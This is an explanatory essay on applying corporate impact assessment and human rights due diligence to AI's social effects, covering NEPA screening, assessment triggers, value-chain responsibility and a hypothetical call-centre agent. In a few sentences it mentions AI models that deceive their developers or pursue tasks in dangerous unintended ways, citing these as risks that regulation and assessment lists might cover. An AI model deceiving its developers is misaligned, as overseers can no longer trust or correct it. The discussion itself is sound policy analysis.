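# Corporate impact assessment and mitigation as a model for governing AI's social effects

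## How companies came to assess their effects, and why this is proposed for AI

Corporate impact assessment is a structured way to work out how a business activity affects people or the environment, and to use the answer to decide whether and how to go ahead. Governments and companies have developed methods for it since about 1970, at first for large building projects and later for supply chains and whole corporations. Since 2018, researchers, think tanks and sustainability consultants have proposed applying these methods to artificial intelligence.

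### What an impact is, and who pays for it

The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) defines an impact as the difference between what would happen with an action and what would happen without it. The difference may be in the condition of people or the environment. It is often not the same as the change from before the action to after it. Suppose a firm installs new software and cuts 300 jobs over the following year. If it would have cut 200 of those jobs anyway because of falling sales, the software's impact is the loss of the other 100. Assessors therefore record a baseline, which describes conditions before the activity, and use it to estimate what would have happened without the activity. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the estimate always rests on argument as well as data.

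Harm is the damage people experience, and a measured impact may capture it well or badly. For example, two dismissed workers add equally to a count of lost jobs, even if one finds a better job within a week and the other loses their home.

Businesses cause some harms that they do not pay for. A factory pays for labour and raw materials, but it does not pay downstream fishermen whose catch its waste has ruined unless a law requires it to. Its product therefore sells for less than it costs society, and the factory makes more of it than it would if it paid the full cost. A firm that cleaned up voluntarily would take on a cost its rivals avoid. Economists call such effects externalities, and Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, counts them among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy.

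Impact assessment covers more than this. When a machine puts clerks out of work, the loss reaches them through the labour market. Economists generally treat such effects separately, because savings for employers and customers may outweigh the lost wages. The clerks are still worse off, and an impact assessment includes their loss.

### Five traditions

The oldest of the traditions is environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of a proposed project that the law usually requires before approval. It began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, known as NEPA, which took effect on 1 January 1970. Its central clause, as printed in the National Park Service's edition of the *National Environmental Policy Act* (2006), told federal agencies to attach a "detailed statement" to every proposal for a major action that would significantly affect the human environment. The statement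 had to cover five things:

- the environmental impact of the action;
- the adverse effects that nobody could avoid if it went ahead;
- the alternatives to it;
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any resources that the action would commit irreversibly.

Agencies also had to consult other agencies with relevant expertise and make the statement public. The duty applied to government, so it affected companies mainly when their projects needed a federal permit. The courts came to interpret it as requiring agencies to study effects but not to avoid them.

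One early environmental impact statement concerned the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. *Measuring Justice*, an essay from the US research institute Data & Society, recounts that the statement covered the pipeline's ecological effects but did not fully examine how the project, with its influx of construction workers, would alter Inuit life. Officials then used the statement to justify building the pipeline. Social impact assessment covers the social effects that such studies leave out. Vanclay (2003), in *International Principles for Social Impact Assessment*, defines it as analysing, monitoring and managing the intended and unintended social consequences, good or bad, of planned interventions.

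An environmental management system (EMS) is a company routine rather than a study of one project. Managers repeatedly plan, act, check the results and correct the plan. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *What is an EMS?* notes that such a system does not itself dictate a level of performance, so a company can set a weak target and still run the system perfectly. The main international standard is ISO 14001. Its publisher, ISO, presents the 2026 edition as a shift from maintaining processes towards measurable results, with closer oversight of suppliers.

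The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which sets standards for sustainability reporting, traces its origin to the outcry over the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. After the spill, two American non-profits, CERES and the Tellus Institute, began work on a universal framework for environmental reporting. They founded GRI in Boston in 1997 and soon widened its scope to include social, economic and governance matters. GRI's *Our vision and mission* dates its first guidelines to 2000 and its formal standards to 2016. The European Union later made sustainability reporting compulsory for many companies, then cut the rules back in 2026.

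Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding, preventing and answering for harms it is involved in. Its founding document is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which apply to companies of every size but create no new obligations in international law. Unlike ordinary risk management, which deals with risks to the company, it deals with harm the company could do to other people. It extends along the value chain, meaning everyone who supplies the company or uses what it sells. Under the principles, a company should stop any harm it causes, and if its product is linked to a harm only through a customer's conduct, it should use whatever leverage it has over that customer.

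### The cycle they share

Types of impact assessment use different terms but follow much the same steps. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Impact Assessment* page lists screening as the first stage of an environmental impact assessment (EIA), to decide which projects need a full study, a partial one or none. The full cycle has eight steps, and EIA and human rights due diligence come closest to covering them all.

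| Step | Environmental impact assessment | Human rights due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to assess | Screening: could the project have significant effects? | Expected of every company, before new activities or major changes and at intervals afterwards |
| Set boundaries | Scoping: which effects, places and alternatives to study | The company's own activities and its business relationships; in a very large value chain, the areas of greatest risk |
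| Measure | Predict conditions with and without the project | Identify who may suffer and how, consulting them directly where possible |
| Rank | Judge which effects are significant | Judge severity: how grave, how widespread, how hard to undo |
| Mitigate | Change the design or choose an alternative | Stop or prevent the harm; use leverage over business partners |
| Report | Publish the study for the authorities and the public | Communicate openly, and report formally where severe harm is possible |
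| Check afterwards | Monitor the project once it is running | Track results with indicators and feedback from those affected |
| Answer to someone | The approving authority and, in some countries, the courts | People with a grievance, through a process for remedy |

Environmental impact assessments (EIAs) and due diligence differ most in their timing. Most of an EIA is done before a single decision, which suits a dam because a dam stays roughly as its engineers built it. Due diligence is ongoing, which seems to better suit an AI system that its developer updates every few months and that customers keep putting to new uses. Most early proposals for AI nevertheless took the EIA as their model.

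### How the idea reached AI

Impact assessment came to AI through government purchasing. In early 2018, New York City was about to set up a task force on the algorithms its agencies used. The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, urged the task force in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) to base its recommendations on impact assessment. In April, the institute published a full procedure, intended only for public agencies, in a second report with the same main title (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018).

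Under their scheme, an agency first publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system". The definition should cover software that assigns children to schools but not a word processor's spell-checker. The agency then discloses each existing or proposed system, assesses its likely effects on fairness and on the communities concerned, and sets out how outside researchers will get access. Members of the public then comment. Anyone who thinks the assessment is inadequate can go to an oversight body and, if the agency will not fix the problems, to court. The agency repeats the process regularly, for instance every two years.

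Reisman and colleagues mainly wanted to borrow NEPA's timing, so that public scrutiny would come before an agency signed a contract. Their example was New Orleans, where the data company Palantir had given the police its analytics platform for free. This made the arrangement less visible to the city council, and the mayor's office let it lapse only after journalists exposed it. Reisman and colleagues conceded that impact statements had by no means solved environmental degradation, but said the statements had made agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informed the public. They also thought the assessments in European data protection law were too closed, because companies don't have to publish them and outside researchers have no built-in right of review. Under their proposal, vendors who wanted public contracts would have to waive trade secrecy over their testing and any evidence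 of unequal effects.

Parts of this soon existed in practice. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* reported in 2021 that EU law provided for privacy impact assessments by companies and that Canada required government agencies using algorithms to complete a checklist-style assessment. Neither amounted to what AI Now had asked for, and Data & Society later found few public examples of completed algorithmic assessments.

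The next proposal was aimed at private developers. In IISD's *Should We Have Impact Assessments for Disruptive Technologies?*, impact assessment specialists Jiří Dusík, Alan Bond and Barry Sadler asked readers to imagine a waste incinerator being built in their local park by a developer with no duty to disclose its risks. No country would allow that, they argued, yet companies release technologies with wide social effects on the same terms. They called this a technological "pre-NEPA" phase. They wanted technology developers to have the same obligation to study effects and alternatives, and consult the public, before deployment.

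In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) drew their case for impact assessment from the industry's own debate. More than 20 firms had by then published AI principles, many of them too vague to act on. Engineers were responsible for product quality and managers for revenue, so no one might be responsible for the wider effects on people's well-being. An assessment would at least turn a phrase like "be socially beneficial" into a list of effects and make people responsible for examining them.

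Other proposals build on environmental, social and governance (ESG) practice, the measures and reports investors use to judge how a company handles matters outside its ordinary accounts. In 2021 Henrik Skaug Sætra proposed judging AI against the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. In 2023 James Brusseau found existing ESG ratings inadequate for AI, and Mardi Witzel and Niraj Bhargava argued in *AI-Related Risk*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, that the new international standards for sustainability reporting should cover AI. ESG is an attractive model because companies already practise it. More than 90 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 share index publish sustainability reports, and ESG has accustomed boards to looking further ahead than the next set of accounts.

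Witzel and Bhargava, who both worked with a firm specialising in AI governance, considered only risks that could cost a company money. This is a serious restriction, because a wave of redundancies would count if it led to a lawsuit or a boycott, but not if it only saved the company wages. The wider rule, double materiality, also counts topics where the company significantly affects the world, whatever the effect on its finances. Only an ESG scheme with the wider rule would do what AI Now or the United Nations had in mind.

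Some evidence suggests that few companies publish their responsible AI policies when disclosure is voluntary. *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG* (Perera, Lee and colleagues, 2024), from a project by Australia's national science agency and an investment manager, draws on interviews with 28 listed companies. About 40 percent had internal policies on responsible AI, but only 10 percent, or about three companies, published them. Of the more than 100 companies invited, those that declined often said their practices were too immature to discuss, so the share across business as a whole is probably lower.

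BSR's *An Impact-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2024) argues that companies should involve their sustainability teams in responsible AI work. BSR, which advises companies on sustainability, observed that data scientists, privacy officers and lawyers tend to run responsible AI programmes and to concentrate on compliance and immediate liability. Sustainability teams already know how to assess human rights effects, consult the people affected and report on a whole value chain, from the workers who label training data to those whose jobs the finished system changes. BSR sells this kind of advice, and its article offers no evidence that companies cause less harm when sustainability teams are in charge. Still, it is plausible that companies have these skills and aren't using them, and using them would cost little.

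### One application, or a whole society

Almost everything governments have tried so far concerns a single AI application. An agency assessing a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending knows who will use it, whom it will score and how judges made decisions before it. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no such defined scope, because thousands of organisations use it in ways its developer did not choose. The effects that worry people most, such as those on employment or the concentration of power, build up across all those uses and across rival models. Schiff and colleagues noted that many of AI's harms come from many systems acting together over time. BSR likewise attributes some long-term effects to the combined use of AI across industries, and recommends that companies study them jointly.

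Researchers have mostly studied the effects of AI that are easier to assess. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review, found that studies of single applications dominate the environmental literature. They mostly examine how AI could save energy and tend to overlook both computing's own environmental impact and systemic effects. On well-being, the review found that the literature expects gains in income and health but damage to employment, equality and social cohesion. An assessment of one product would not detect these society-wide outcomes. *Expert Assessment* (2025) offers a framework for auditing the systemic environmental risks of AI, including frontier models, but it is based on a literature review, interviews and three illustrative cases, and is far from a tested procedure. Strategic environmental assessment is a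 partial precedent because it examines a government's policy or plan instead of a single project. However, it requires a plan and a public body responsible for it, and nobody has a plan for the spread of AI through an economy.

An invented case falls between the two levels. A developer builds a customer-service agent on a frontier model and licenses it to 40 client firms, which together employ 50,000 call-centre workers. The developer decides what the agent can do and on what terms clients may use it. The clients are the deployers, the organisations that put the system to use. Each decides how many calls to hand over, how many staff to keep and how easily a caller can still reach a person. Some workers may lose their jobs, while others may find theirs easier or spend the day on angry calls that the agent could not settle. Callers may get quicker answers, or worse ones if they speak with an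 unfamiliar accent. Any one client could study its own call centre much as a federal agency studies a road. That study would not show the effects on a town where several of the clients are the main employers, or on wages once other developers sell similar agents to the rest of the industry.

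## Deciding what needs an assessment, and when

Agencies don't have time to study every decision in depth, so an EIA starts with screening. Under the US law, NEPA, screening sorts proposals into three tiers.

The lightest tier is the categorical exclusion. An agency decides in advance that a type of action does not normally have significant effects, and then needs only to check that a proposal fits the category. The Forest Service used an exclusion to remove fire-killed trees from 475 acres and finished the review in 16 days, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026). If no exclusion fits and the agency doesn't know whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment. This shorter study ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to prepare a full environmental impact statement, the top tier.

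About 99 percent of NEPA reviews end at one of the two lower tiers, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The council, the White House office that oversees NEPA, has no government-wide figures on how long the lower tiers take. Environmental assessments that the Department of Transportation both began and finished between 2021 and 2023 averaged 9.6 months.

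Because there are so few full statements, whoever writes the list of exclusions has a lot of influence over what gets assessed. Federal agencies adopted 195 exclusions between January 2025 and June 2026, by the White House's count. The Department of Energy created one for advanced nuclear reactors in response to presidential orders. An exclusion can reflect a government's priorities as well as evidence that a category is harmless.

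### What a full statement involves

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Litigating the Future* (2025) divides the process into 13 steps, some of which apply only in certain cases. In outline:

1. The agency decides that a proposal needs a full statement, sets a timetable and coordinates with other agencies.
2. It publishes a notice of intent.
3. It settles which effects and alternatives to study (scoping) and writes a draft.
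4. It publishes the draft, and members of the public comment.
5. It answers each substantive comment, revises the draft and files the final statement.
6. It issues a record of decision, which approves or rejects the project.
7. It sees to any mitigation and monitoring, and writes a supplement if one becomes necessary.
8. Opponents may take the agency to court.

For environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2018, the Council on Environmental Quality (2020) found that the draft took longest, with an average of 58.4 percent of the time passing between the notice of intent and the draft. Another 32.2 percent passed between the draft and the final statement, and 9.4 percent between the final statement and the decision. Completing the review does not itself grant or deny approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development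 Act (SPEED Act)*. Other laws generally govern the permit.

Agencies are getting faster, according to the newest official figures. For final statements issued in 2024, the Council on Environmental Quality put the median time from notice to final statement at 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. About 41 percent took two years or less. A few statements take far longer. Of 1,903 issued between 2010 and 2024, 15 took between 13 and 14 years. These cases pull up the average, so critics and defenders of NEPA can quote very different numbers. From 2021 to 2024, the mean time from notice to decision was 3.8 years, while the median was 2.5. These times also include periods when work had stopped, sometimes because of the applicant and not the agency.

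Environmental impact statements are long as well as slow to produce. Federal rules used to recommend fewer than 150 pages for the text of a final statement, or 300 for an unusually complex proposal. In a sample from 2013 to 2018, the Council on Environmental Quality (2020) found that drafts averaged 575 pages, with a median of 397.

Congress and the administration have since tried to shorten the process. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline and page limits for full statements. *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), from the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, associates those limits with a modest cut in the length of statements for energy projects. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, a later amendment lets applicants pay 125 percent of the cost of a review in return for a one-year deadline for a full statement or a 180-day deadline for an environmental assessment. In January 2026 the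 Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the repeal of the government-wide rules. The Interior Department can now use emergency procedures to permit some energy and mineral projects in under 28 days.

The largest change came on 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which requires reviews for fewer projects. The new exclusions include some geothermal tests and some infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million (Johansson, 2026, *BAAJA and NEPA*). Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that the act also cuts the time opponents have to sue from up to six years to 150 days. Courts could previously halt a project if its review was flawed, but now they can only send the review back for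 correction while the project goes ahead. The lawyer David Bookbinder, a critic of the bill, said in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that the shorter deadline mattered less than it seemed, because anyone who had followed a review could decide within 150 days whether to sue. He argued that the new limits on the courts would make NEPA unenforceable.

### Whether review delays good projects

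Supporters of these changes argue that NEPA delays good projects as well as bad ones. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the law a "veto point", because a rule that once only required disclosure now lets opponents hold up any project. Wind and solar farms are the usual examples. Joule Post cites a 2025 study by the research institute Resources for the Future, which found that opponents had challenged nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that completed full statements. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, against 38 months for the rest. The lawsuits probably don't account for the whole gap, because opponents may choose the most contentious projects, which would have been slow anyway. The Breakthrough Institute studied 387 appeal court cases and found that agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, but litigation still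 delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average.

Defenders reply that hardly any projects need a full environmental impact statement. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports regulation, notes that by some estimates up to 98 percent of decisions avoid one, and concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. Rushed reviews may also lead to more lawsuits. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, found that agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face litigation, and that longer preparation was associated with more victories in court. These are only correlations, and the Forest Service's logging projects might attract lawsuits however carefully it reviewed them.

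The defenders' reply is right about ordinary decisions, but it gives a bridge repair the same weight as an offshore wind farm. The small share of decisions that get a full statement includes many of the largest projects. A frontier model would presumably belong in that group, so the 98 percent figure should not reassure its developers much. Still, the figures show that a country can require assessment in principle for a vast range of activities and spare nearly all of them a long study.

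### What should trigger an assessment of AI

A company that releases an AI model often needs no federal permit, so a duty to assess AI needs a different trigger from NEPA's. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares the main candidates. The paper is about regulating frontier AI, especially severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that deceive their developers, but much of its reasoning also applies to impact assessments.

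One possible trigger for an assessment is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and, after an amendment, cost at least $100 million in computing. A developer can estimate both numbers before training starts. But a model below the threshold can still be highly capable. OpenAI's o1 models, also released in September 2024, improve their answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question. The smaller one, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. People also disagree about whether to count the compute used in failed training runs or in generating training data with another model. And as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers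 more models that are far from the frontier.

Measured capability is closer to what regulators care about, but if a company's duties begin when it discovers a dangerous ability, the company has a reason not to look for one. Researchers also disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate large developers as entities rather than model by model. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI, a figure they offer only as an illustration. They compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can work product by product because a drug stays the same once shipped. AI companies' budgets change more slowly than their models and are easier for legislators to follow. A high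 spending threshold also spares start-ups. Regulators could also examine matters beyond any one model, such as how a company vets its staff, guards its research secrets or uses its own models internally.

A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to fail, since the law has dealt with similar evasion in banking and bankruptcy, and only a handful of firms could plausibly be at the frontier. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the threshold, and admit they have no very good answer to it.

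The remaining option is to regulate uses. Its supporters say it leaves developers free to experiment. It also puts the assessment where the system affects people, which matters because the same model can suggest a recipe or help decide an insurance claim. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that an assessment might be reasonable for the insurance claim. Their main example of what can go wrong is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required "algorithmic impact assessments" for AI systems involved in decisions about jobs, banking, healthcare and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. Ball and Ramakrishnan also say that users can do little about faults that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive.

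The Texas problem looks like a failure of screening. A list of categorical exclusions could have removed job advertisements from the bill with one line, but it would only partly answer the objection, because officials can list only the uses they already know. The paperwork would then fall on new uses, which Ball and Ramakrishnan worry most about discouraging.

None of these triggers would reliably catch the job losses in the invented call-centre case. Compute and capability are features of the underlying model, and they are the same whether or not anyone builds a customer-service agent on it. If the agent's developer uses another company's model, it may spend far less than $1 billion. A law like the Texas bill might apply when the agent refuses a caller a bank service, but redundancies would probably fall outside it because the client's managers decide how many staff to keep. A trigger for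 job losses would have to refer to the scale of use, such as the number of jobs in the operations the agent takes over. The developer's size seems the best trigger for severe risks that arise in training, and the scale and type of use the best for most social effects, so a law could include both.

### Assessing something that keeps changing

Even with a good trigger, it's hard to choose when to do the assessment. Before training, a developer doesn't know what the model will be able to do, let alone what customers will do with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think capabilities are hardest to judge during training and may not be settled until training ends. After release, the developer can observe much more, but changes are harder to make. A customer that has closed a call centre cannot easily rehire the staff. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who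 described it in 1980.

The pace of AI makes it harder to time an assessment. If an agency had begun an impact statement on o1 when OpenAI released it in September 2024, the 2024 median of 26 months would have put completion in November 2026. Within a few months of o1's release, OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched it in mathematics and coding. A 28-day review would keep up better, but it would not give the assessor any more evidence about how clients will use a system they have not yet bought.

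One answer is to assess a class of systems once. NEPA lets agencies write a broad "programmatic" review of a type of project, then build on it with shorter "tiered" reviews of individual projects. CATF (2026) found that the median tiered statement was faster than a standard one. But agencies seldom use the method. Programmatic and tiered reviews made up only 161 of the 1,326 more detailed reviews of low-carbon energy that CATF counted. For AI, someone could study customer-service agents in general, and each client could then add a few pages about its own staff and callers. This works only while new members of the class resemble the old ones. A class defined by use, such as answering customers' calls, would probably last longer than one defined by model size, since o1-mini showed how quickly size can stop being a guide to ability.

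Another answer is to reassess only after significant changes. Federal agencies already do something similar when they supplement an old statement, as they did for 106 actions between 2019 and 2024. It is harder to say what counts as a significant change in AI, because developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid defining a "new model" by having large developers disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. That suits the dangers they have in mind, but a rule for social effects would also have to count changes in how the software is used. A client could keep the same software but raise the agent's share of calls from a fifth to four fifths, which could matter more to the workers than any upgrade.

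The third answer is continuing due diligence by the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that large developers regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in their systems, and how they tested for them. No one has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, and companies can release systems without waiting for a report. But this gives up the early public scrutiny that Reisman and colleagues wanted to borrow from NEPA. A company that reports every six months can release a system the day after a report and have it running in 40 firms before the next report.

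These approaches work better together than alone. In the call-centre case, the developer could do one study of the effects common to all 40 clients and keep it up to date. Each client would write a short assessment before signing its contract, and would reopen the assessment if it wanted to hand over many more calls. The first few clients could start by handing over a small share of their calls, which would produce some evidence about the effects on jobs and callers while the other clients could still change their plans.

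## Deciding whose effects count and who is consulted

If the developer and its 40 clients share the assessment, they have to decide which effects each must account for. The agent runs on chips from one company and electricity from another, and low-paid contract workers may have labelled the calls used to train it. Companies already have two ways of drawing such boundaries, one for greenhouse gases and one for human rights.

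### The three emission scopes

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for counting corporate emissions, divides them into three scopes:

- Scope 1 covers emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as its boilers, vehicles and generators.
- Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys.
- Scope 3 covers everything else along the value chain, from making the goods the company buys to customers' use of what it sells.

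One company's scope 1 emissions are often another's scope 2 or 3. The overlap is deliberate, because both companies may be able to reduce those emissions.

The scope an AI developer's emissions fall under depends on how it gets its computing power. If it owns a data centre, emissions from the electricity it buys fall under scope 2, and those from any gas turbines it runs on site fall under scope 1. If it rents servers from a cloud company, nearly all of these emissions move to scope 3. Emissions from making the chips fall under scope 3 either way. A developer that reports only scopes 1 and 2 can therefore appear to have low emissions because it rents. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, say that scope 3 should cover a system's whole life, including its use after release. They also note that researchers have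 neglected emissions from hardware manufacturing, which are harder to trace than those from computing.

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so it makes sense to sort emissions by source. Sorting by scope is less useful for harm to people. If one company imposes impossible deadlines on a supplier and another merely buys from the same supplier, both would report injuries to the supplier's workers under something like scope 3, although the first company is much more to blame.

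### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations' Guiding Principles instead sort harms by whether the company caused them, contributed to them or is directly linked to them. Ruggie (2016), who led the drafting of the principles, explained in a letter that each category carries a different responsibility.

A company causes a harm when its own acts or omissions bring it about, for example when it underpays its staff. It should stop the harm, or prevent it if it has not happened yet.

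A company contributes to a harm when its conduct helps someone else cause it. For example, a retailer might double an order at the last minute, knowing that the factory will make its staff work through the night. The retailer should end its own part in the harm and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the factory's wrongful practices, to reduce any harm that remains.

A company is directly linked to a harm it neither caused nor contributed to if a business partner's conduct connects the harm to the company's operations, products or services. The company should use any leverage it has over the partner to reduce the harm. If it has none, it can try to gain some by offering training or incentives, or by acting together with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would itself hurt people. It may stay with a partner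 it cannot replace, but it must then be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and accept any damage to its reputation, finances or legal position. The worse the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change.

The distinction matters most when harm has already happened. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, expects a company to provide or cooperate in a remedy if it caused or contributed to the harm. Its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) does not extend that expectation to companies that are only linked to the harm.

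These duties cover a company's customers as well as its suppliers. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*, the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies now expressly cover organisations that license a company's product, and foreseeable misuse of it. Under the guidelines, a company can also contribute to harm done by individual users, and should take precautions before and at the point of sale. An AI developer's responsibility therefore continues after a client signs the licence.

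### The AI value chain

The OECD sorts companies in the AI value chain into three groups. The first supplies inputs such as data, labelling, code, money, computing and hardware. The second designs, builds, tests, releases and operates AI systems. The third uses them in its own business, and includes banks and manufacturers that would not call themselves technology companies. One company can belong to several groups. The OECD uses "deploying" to mean making a system available, while the EU's AI Act uses "deployers" to mean organisations that use AI systems.

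The guidance excludes mining raw materials and manufacturing hardware components, which other OECD documents cover. This avoids duplication but makes it easy for an AI company to leave responsibility for those stages to someone else.

Most work on AI has the same gap. *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reviews the impact assessments, audits and certificates that companies use to show their systems are lawful, ethical and reliable. These mostly concern harm to individuals at or after the point of use. They tend to miss upstream effects such as pollution from mines, the energy and water used in training, and data labelling that companies outsource to low-income countries. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, which accounts for over 70 percent of the world's cobalt mining, an estimated 40,000 or more of the workers are children. A system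 can pass every test of fairness and transparency without anyone examining these upstream effects.

Thomas and colleagues argue that AI companies should join the schemes that already check supply chains, and add only what is new, such as emissions from training. This is their reply to the objection that mining is not really an AI problem because cobalt also goes into laptops. Their approach seems right, but it will be slow. Intel needed more than four years to understand its own supply chain, which had over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries. A small firm that builds an agent on someone else's model could not do the same, but it could start with the areas of greatest risk, as the Guiding Principles allow.

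Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models. Only about 8 percent contained anything on the labour of data labellers and content moderators. Reporting on environmental impact was once fairly common but fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Outside researchers test models for bias in far more detail than developers do, but they cannot find out what a labeller earned or how much power a training run used unless the developer discloses it. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

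The UN categories can be applied along the whole chain, though which one fits a company usually depends on what it does rather than where it sits in the chain. A developer contributes to poor conditions for data workers if it sets rates too low for the contractor to pay decently. If the contractor breaks a fair contract, the developer is only linked to the harm. It will also usually be only linked to abuses at a chip factory or a power company. Downstream, it may contribute to harassment by a user if the misuse was easy to foresee and it took no precautions. The victim of that harassment is a bystander who has no contract with anyone in the chain and would not appear in a survey of customers.

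### Four effects of the customer-service agent

The table sorts four possible effects of the invented customer-service agent.

| Effect | Developer | Client firm |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre staff lose their jobs | Linked, or contributes | Causes |
| Callers with unfamiliar accents get worse answers | Contributes | Causes |
| Contract workers label abusive calls for very low pay | Contributes, or linked | Linked |
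| Callers' recordings become training data without their agreement | Causes | Contributes |

The developer causes the harm to callers' privacy because it decides what to train on. It contributes to the unequal service because it built speech recognition that works badly for some accents. Its part in the labellers' low pay depends on the rates and deadlines it set. Job losses are the hardest to classify. If the developer only licenses a capable agent, it is linked to any redundancies that follow. If its sales staff show clients how many jobs they could cut and base the price on that number, it is hard to deny that the developer contributes to the losses.

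A client causes the redundancies because its own managers decide on them. It also causes the unequal service, because the people affected are its customers and it could let them reach a person. A client that can test the agent before using it has little excuse for this, even if the developer is arguably the real cause. The client contributes to the privacy harm if it passed on recordings without telling callers. It is linked to the labellers only through the product it licenses.

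Developers have a reason to describe themselves as only "linked" to nearly every harm, because that description spares them from paying for a remedy. An assessment should give the evidence for each description, such as sales material or a labelling contract, so that others can dispute it.

A human rights test can also miss the harm done by job losses. The Guiding Principles apply to internationally recognised rights, including a right to work, but an employer that gives proper notice and severance pay may not have infringed any right, even though the dismissed workers are worse off. For AI's social effects, it would be better to borrow the three categories and apply them to any serious loss.

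The developer has the most leverage before a client signs. It could make the licence conditional on early notice to staff and an easy way to reach a human. A single client has little influence over how the developer treats its labellers, but several large clients could jointly ask for evidence of what the labellers earn.

### Which effects to look for

The OECD's guidance has no fixed list of AI's harms because the OECD wanted the guidance to stay current as the risks change. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls this a serious gap, though it finds the guidance useful. A company without a list may look only for the harms it already expects.

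Solaiman and colleagues offer a list, which they developed through workshops and literature reviews. It has two parts. An assessor can examine seven effects in the system itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it:

- bias and stereotypes
- cultural values and sensitive content, such as hate speech
- worse performance for some groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs, which limit who can build or use such systems
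- the labour of data workers and content moderators

The other five appear only when people use the system in society:

- loss of trust and autonomy, including overreliance on what a system produces
- inequality, marginalisation and violence
- concentration of authority
- effects on jobs and creative work
- effects on the wider ecosystem, including gaps in resources between countries

Before release, a developer can play the same question to its agent in 20 accents and count the mistakes. But whether those mistakes shut some people out of banking depends on which banks use the agent and what else those banks offer. To assess effects on jobs, Solaiman and colleagues suggest comparing the system's work with a person's to see whether it is likely to replace them, then tracking unemployment, pay for particular skills, and the kinds of job that appear and disappear.

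Reuel and colleagues used only the first part of the list in their study, because developers control those effects and often know little about how customers will use a model. This is fair when comparing developers' reports, but it would be a poor way to divide the work of assessment, because nobody would then study the effects on society.

The list has gaps for advanced AI. It concentrates on harms that are already documented or that follow directly from current and emerging methods, and it leaves out AI in robots, vehicles and drones. It includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, but only as things people might use AI for. It has no category for a system that deceives its developer or pursues a task in dangerous ways nobody intended, and no separate heading for dependence on a chatbot for company. Its coverage of concentration of authority includes surveillance, weapons and the spread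 of one culture's norms, but not a small group using AI to take control of a government. An assessor of a frontier model would have to fill these gaps. The list also deals mainly with harms, so a benefit such as quicker answers for callers would need a separate entry.

### Finding and consulting the people affected

Social impact assessors usually begin with a profile of the community, which covers who lives there, how they earn a living, and who depends on the land or water that a project would change. They then hold public meetings, run surveys and interview people who might not speak up in front of their neighbours or employer. Thomas and colleagues report that this has worked well with rural and indigenous communities near mines and infrastructure projects, but they found little sign of anyone using it for the AI supply chain. One difficulty is that an AI system's users and bystanders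 may live anywhere, while the people affected by a mine mostly live near it.

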